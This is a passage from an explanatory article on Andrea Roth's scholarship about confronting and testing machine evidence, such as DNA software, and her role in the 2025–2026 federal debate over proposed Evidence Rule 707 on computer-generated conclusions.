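Impeachment by inconsistency would have applied most directly to conflicting runs of STRmix. TrueAllele's result was more like the testimony of a rival expert. For such cases, Roth suggests a corroboration rule requiring a second machine to support the first one's result. She writes that this rule would have ended Hillary's case before trial, but it probably would not have, since prosecutors took him to trial even after losing the STRmix result. In the interview, she also acknowledged that a second program may not exist, or may make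 the same mistakes as the first.

### Confronting a machine

Roth also argues that software whose output accuses a defendant can be a "witness" under the Confrontation Clause. One of the abuses that concerned the framers was trial by affidavit. A justice of the peace questioned an accuser in private, and the Crown used the written statement at trial, where the defendant could not challenge the accuser. Software built for prosecutions can have a similar effect, because it turns inputs chosen by the state into an official-looking accusation that no person has to take responsibility for.

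Current law is mostly against Roth. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court limited the Confrontation Clause to "testimonial" hearsay, which roughly means out-of-court statements made to establish facts for a prosecution. Lower courts have routinely refused to apply the Clause to breath tests, DNA results and Google Earth. Roth's view that machine output isn't hearsay makes her position harder, because a right that covers only hearsay would not cover that output. She has to persuade the Court to drop the hearsay limit, or at least to stop the state from avoiding the Clause by replacing a human accuser with a program.

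She would also read "confronted" more broadly, as a right to meaningful impeachment. She relies partly on *Jencks v. United States* (1957), which made prosecutors disclose their witnesses' earlier statements, although the Court did not base that decision on the Sixth Amendment. Under this reading, a defendant might get written answers about a program's settings or have an expert present during the test. Roth accepts that reformers may do better with ordinary evidence rules. But a state can repeal those rules, and without a constitutional right it could admit machine results with no test of reliability.

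### Processes and people

Cheng and Nunn (2019), in *Beyond the Witness*, also think that evidence law relies too much on witnesses. To find out whether a chair was made carefully, a court would once have questioned the craftsman. If the chair came from a factory, the design and the quality checks matter much more than anything a production-line worker remembers. They therefore want separate rules for "process-based" evidence, with more disclosure and more testing.

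In her reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Roth welcomes most of the reforms but rejects the division between people and processes. Cheng and Nunn thought the Supreme Court was wrong in 2009 to require live testimony from the analyst behind a laboratory certificate, because the result came from a standard process. Roth points out that the analyst had also personally vouched for the machine's cleaning and calibration. Human testimony has standardized parts too. An eyewitness who picks someone out of a set of photographs may be sincere, so cross-examination may achieve little, and the jury would learn more from a video of the procedure. Roth's view seems better, since the most important mistakes in a DNA case could be in the software, the sample or the analyst's choices.

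In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth (2023) argues that evidence law narrowed in the mid-nineteenth century, when cross-examination became a lawyer's skill and courts concentrated on insincerity, the human failing that cross-examination exposes best. Machines and animals now escape proper scrutiny, as do people whose hearsay reaches the jury without their testifying. She suggests that a right to test machine evidence might have been easier to defend in 1823 than in 2023.

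### From the Cambridge chapter to the 2025 reforms

Roth's chapter in a Cambridge University Press book turns these ideas into principles for governments. It puts more weight on testing before trial because the same software, unlike an eyewitness, may be used in thousands of cases. Independent experts could examine secret code confidentially, much as regulators examine new drugs. Defense representatives would have a say in how developers design and test the programs. Defendants could also use the state's technology to look for evidence of innocence, even if prosecutors had not used it in their case.

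The chapter also recommends that governments define fairness before they test for it. ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, wrongly labeled Black people dangerous much more often than white people. The program's maker answered that the same score meant the same risk for both groups. Both statements can be true, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, a program generally cannot have equal error rates for both groups and also give scores that mean the same risk for each.

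Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, want a stricter rule, under which public authorities would use only algorithms whose reasoning people can follow. Roth told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that this would be better than the present system. She was less sure of their claim that it would not reduce accuracy, and deferred to computer scientists on that. Her main worry was that legislatures are unlikely to ban every opaque commercial program soon. They could do a lot in the meantime to test the ones that courts already use.

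In that April 2025 interview she named several changes she considered realistic. The opposing party should have access to the program for a meaningful period before trial. Courts should admit its results only if independent researchers can buy licenses to audit it. Validation studies should show that the program works on samples like the one in the case, such as a tiny sample from several related people. The party using the program should hand over the program's earlier outputs about the same case or sample. A small change to Rule 806, which already covers absent human speakers, would let lawyers impeach a machine with its inconsistent outputs.

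Roth said that she and others at Berkeley had tried to get research licenses for both programs in *Hillary*. TrueAllele's maker refused outright, and STRmix's maker set what she called "impossible conditions". She did not describe the conditions, so it is hard to judge whether the company had a reasonable concern about its code. TrueAllele's maker has offered defendants limited access without the source code, but a defense expert preparing for one trial mostly needs to examine one sample. Researchers with a license could run thousands of DNA mixtures from known contributors and find out where the program starts to fail.

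## Her part in the debate over a federal rule for computer output

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence. Its members are judges and practicing lawyers, including a federal public defender and a representative of the Justice Department. The committee is one of five that advise the Judicial Conference, the policymaking body of the federal courts, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. A new rule must go through a parent committee, public comment, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court. It then takes effect unless Congress stops it. Many states model their rules on the federal ones, so a change could eventually reach state courts, which hear most criminal cases.

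The committee began studying AI in 2023, and Roth helped it from the start. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, was her law school classmate. At the hearing on January 29, 2026, Professor Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts, thanked her for answering all his emails, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026).

The version of Rule 707 that the committee published in August 2025 was two sentences long. The first applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's reliability requirements. The second sentence exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers or electronic scales. Under this rule, having a clerk authenticate the printout in the post office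 case would no longer be enough, and the prosecutor would have to persuade the judge that the program's result was reliable.

### The gap in the existing rules

Some commenters thought draft Rule 707 would create a new way to get computer results into court without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Roth had already answered this worry in her January 15 written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, saying that the existing rules let parties introduce such results without an expert and that Rule 707 would add a requirement where there was almost none.

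Relevant evidence is admissible unless some rule excludes it, and neither the hearsay rule nor Rule 702 covers a computer's conclusion offered without an expert. The remaining requirement is authentication, which a party can meet under Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that the process "produces an accurate result", but the judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could believe this. Under Rule 702, the judge must personally find it more likely than not that the method is reliable.

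The language about accurate results dates from 1968, when the drafters had IBM counting machines and computerized business records in mind. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has also let a party replace the live witness with a certificate from someone who knows the system. Roth thinks courts could admit a breath-test reading, a ChatGPT answer or a DNA likelihood ratio this way. The other side can still object that the result is unreliable, but Capra pointed out in a memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) that no rule expressly requires all evidence to be reliable.

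Her main example was *United States v. Daniels* (2023). Federal prosecutors in Southern California wanted a lay (non-expert) witness to present results from Cellebrite, a program that extracts data from phones. An FBI examiner had sworn that basic extraction takes about five minutes to learn and that "the software does all the work". The court refused to allow the lay testimony.

Roth thought the FBI had described the situation accurately. Many experts who use such programs understand them only in general terms and more or less push a button. Calling one to testify makes the judge examine the software under Rule 702, so a party that realizes how little the expert adds has a reason not to call one. She warned that another judge might allow what the *Daniels* court had refused, or that the government might use a certificate next time.

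*Daniels* also supports the other side of the argument, because a judge stopped the prosecutors without any new rule. *United States v. Gafford* (2025) is a better example of how low the threshold is. A woman who suspected her mail was going missing put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and followed it to a mail carrier's house. She could not explain how an AirTag works, but she had done a test run by mailing something to her brother. The federal appeals court found this sufficient under Rule 901(b)(9). Capra said the testimony was enough only because the standard is so low. Still, Rule 707 might not have changed the result, because Roth herself thinks judges can take judicial notice that some location data is reliable.

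In a drug trafficking case, *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of decrypted messages with a vague certificate and no one who could explain the decryption. The judge excluded the spreadsheets for lack of authentication. Capra thought relying on authentication was risky, because it is not really about reliability and another judge could easily have admitted them. None of the three is a known case of a jury relying on false computer output. Roth acknowledged that parties rarely try to avoid Rule 702 in this way and called the proposal "somewhat anticipatory".

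### What she asked the committee to change

Roth wanted the committee to delete the exemption for simple scientific instruments. She argued that a digital thermometer is not simple, because most people don't know how it works, and that a prosecutor could call DNA software simple because it uses well-known statistics. She preferred judicial notice, which would cover a thermometer or a spreadsheet's averaging function. Anything open to reasonable dispute would need a hearing. She cited a 2014 article by Jeffrey Bellin and Andrew Guthrie Ferguson on using judicial notice for online information.

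She also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence", which many people found too broad, with "computer-generated conclusion". She advised against "opinion", because a party could avoid the rule by arguing that only people have opinions. For a similar reason, she did not want the rule to cover only generative AI or machine learning. At the hearing she gave the example of TrueAllele, the DNA program from the Hillary case, which has 170,000 lines of code but by her account uses neither.

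Other commenters objected that Rule 702 was written for people and fits machines badly, since it refers to an expert's "knowledge" and "testimony". Roth agreed the wording was awkward but thought it was easy to fix. She drafted a version that left out both words and applied the same tests to a "conclusion" instead.

Her most detailed request concerned the committee note, the official commentary that judges use to interpret a rule. Under the published note, judges would consider whether a program's training and validation data resembled the case at hand. Roth wanted them to also consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the program, and whether the parties and outside researchers could get research licenses. Some developers, she wrote, offer licenses with impossible restrictions, such as a veto over publication of researchers' results. She did not name a company, but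 this may be the kind of condition she had complained about in her 2025 interview.

Judges should also consider whether the other side has received the kind of information it would get about a human expert. A judge would treat missing information as a reason to doubt the program, much as judges now treat a method's lack of testing or publication. Neither factor would force a company to disclose anything.

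The draft note suggested that judges could warn jurors that machines make mistakes. Roth did not object to the warning but insisted that it could not replace the reliability test. Jurors who hear that software can be wrong still cannot tell whether the program in their case was wrong about the sample.

Roth wrote that a modified rule would be a significant improvement, but that it would also be reasonable for the committee to table the proposal for 12 to 24 months and see what happened in the courts. Publishing the proposal had already drawn lawyers' attention to the problem.

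### Objections and her answers

The Justice Department opposed the rule from the beginning. It cast the only dissenting vote in May 2025, when the committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Its representative said then that Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence and that the proposal was an attempt to regulate future needs, the National Law Review reported. A year later the department said it would rather have no Rule 707 at all, and that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence.

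Roth answered that judges may apply *Daubert* when no expert testifies but do not have to, and she knew of no case law that requires it. The department is probably right that the problem is uncommon, but its first argument is weak. If Rule 702 already covered this evidence, Rule 707 would change very little, and federal prosecutors themselves tried to do without an expert in *Daniels*. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May that defenders were already seeing such evidence.

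Lawyers on both sides of civil cases thought the rule was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that judges would hold *Daubert* hearings about the time stamp on a text message or a truck's electronic log. It wanted a rule limited to machine learning, with an exemption for instruments in routine use. Roth replied that the rule would not cover time stamps, because it would apply only to the sort of analytical conclusion that an expert would otherwise give. She added that an exemption for routine use would be dangerous, because crime laboratories routinely use DNA software.

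Kaitlyn Stone, a litigator at Barnes & Thornburg, predicted expensive fights over training data that developers of large language models would refuse to hand over. Without that data, a party might never be able to prove that a model's answer was reliable. Roth said judges already deal with these questions whenever an expert relies on software. Capra's memo cites as an example a New York trust dispute in which an expert had checked his damages figure with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember his prompt. The court tried Copilot itself, got a different figure each time from the same prompt, and found the expert's calculations untrustworthy.

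This is a good answer to the claim that *Daubert* cannot work for AI. Roth's claim that the rule should not increase expenses is less convincing. She compared a case under Rule 707 with one where an expert testifies, and those costs would be similar. But a party that now needs only a certificate would have to pay for a reliability hearing, and so would its opponent. The expense may well be worth it, since the party now saves money by skipping the test the rule is meant to impose.

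Disclosure was a more practical problem. In civil cases, parties must hand over expert reports well before trial, but Robert Friedman of King & Spalding pointed out that this duty does not clearly cover a computer's conclusion offered without an expert. The other side might see only an entry on an exhibit list. When Furman asked whether Rule 707 should require notice, Roth said it would help a great deal. She added that under the existing rules a party might get neither notice nor a *Daubert* hearing.

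Some critics wanted the rule to always require an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was concerned about police officers who testify that they used a tool as trained but do not know how it works. An officer might present a facial recognition result as a match when the software had produced a long list of candidates. A manufacturer's documents would not solve this, because nobody can cross-examine a document and the manufacturer wants to sell its product.

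Roth agreed that an expert requirement would be appropriate, but she thought an expert's assurance that a program works, like a programmer's, would not be enough without evidence about the program itself. She did not expect the requirement to hurt people who can't afford experts, because they could still use something like Google Earth through judicial notice.

### The May 2026 redraft

The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline. Three supported the rule without qualification, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. At its May 7 meeting, the committee considered three new versions and preferred one of them. Ten days later, Furman (2026) sent that version to the parent committee in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

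| Roth's position in January | The May draft |
|---|---|
| Delete the exemption for simple scientific instruments and rely on judicial notice | Deletes it and exempts facts that qualify for judicial notice |
| State Rule 702's tests without "knowledge" or "testimony" | Does so in similar words |
| Say "computer-generated conclusion" | Says "artificial intelligence" and defines it |
| Accept an expert requirement if judges also examine the program | Ordinarily requires an expert, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances |
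| Accept a notice requirement | Requires reasonable notice to the other side |
| Consider independent evaluation and research licenses | Lists both in the committee note |
| Consider what the other side has learned about the program | Lists this in the committee note |
| State that a jury instruction cannot replace the reliability test | Recommends considering an instruction, without this statement |

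Others deserve some of the credit for the points in the table that match Roth's advice. She told the hearing herself that there was a clear consensus against the instruments exemption. Many others had asked for notice, and Furman had suggested it before she spoke. Her influence is easiest to see in the committee note, where the references to "meaningfully available research licenses" and to information "analogous" to what a human expert would disclose are very close to the wording of her testimony.

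The new term, "artificial intelligence", is the clearest departure from her advice. She had warned against a rule that left out complex programs like TrueAllele, though she had not objected to the term itself. The May draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Congress wrote that definition in 2020 for a law promoting AI research.

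TrueAllele easily meets part of this definition. It runs on a computer, people set its objective, and the definition doesn't require machine learning. But it calculates how well the DNA evidence fits two explanations of a past event, which is not obviously a prediction and even less obviously a recommendation or a decision. A prosecutor who wanted to avoid Rule 707 could call the program a statistical calculator.

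The defense could answer that the committee note describes AI as making predictions or drawing "inferences from existing data", which is what TrueAllele does. The defense probably has the better argument, but it depends heavily on the note, which doesn't bind judges as a rule does. Adding the word "inferences" to the definition would remove most of the doubt. Breath-test machines raise the same problem, since their readings are also estimates.

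The redraft may not cover *Daniels* either. Furman said the new term would make clear that the rule did not apply to faxes, emails or cellphone extractions. Roth, who attended the May meeting remotely as an invited guest, seemed to accept this. She said it depended on whether Cellebrite was just copying data or analyzing it, for example to identify someone's key contacts.

According to the minutes, she said that the new versions "nicely addressed" the public comments, and there is no record of her objecting to the new term. But she asked for an exception to the notice requirement when a party has good cause, because a defendant may learn only during trial that they need an expert. The draft in Furman's report has no such exception.

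### Where the proposal stands

The committee postponed publishing the redraft for comment so that technologists and litigators could examine it in the fall, together with a draft rule on deepfakes. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called this a dramatic delay, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The parent committee took no action on the rule in June. Roth had recommended a pause as one option, and the shorter period she suggested would run until January 2027.

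PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* announced that the committee would next meet in Boston in October. The symposium planned for that month was to consider whether the two rules were needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. It is unclear what the committee decided there or whether Roth took part. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The obstacles included the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

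Shelving Rule 707 would leave the gap open, and Bellin, whose work on judicial notice Roth had cited, wants to close it differently. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to the abstract that Solum (2026) published in October in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. A police officer could not then simply tell the jury that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the culprit, though some AI statements would still be admissible. The advantage is a clear default, since the evidence stays out unless a party finds a reason to admit it. But Roth has argued since 2017 that hearsay is the wrong rule for machines, and Bellin's proposal would have its own problem with definitions. If TrueAllele does not count as AI, its likelihood ratio could still go to a jury on the basis of a certificate.
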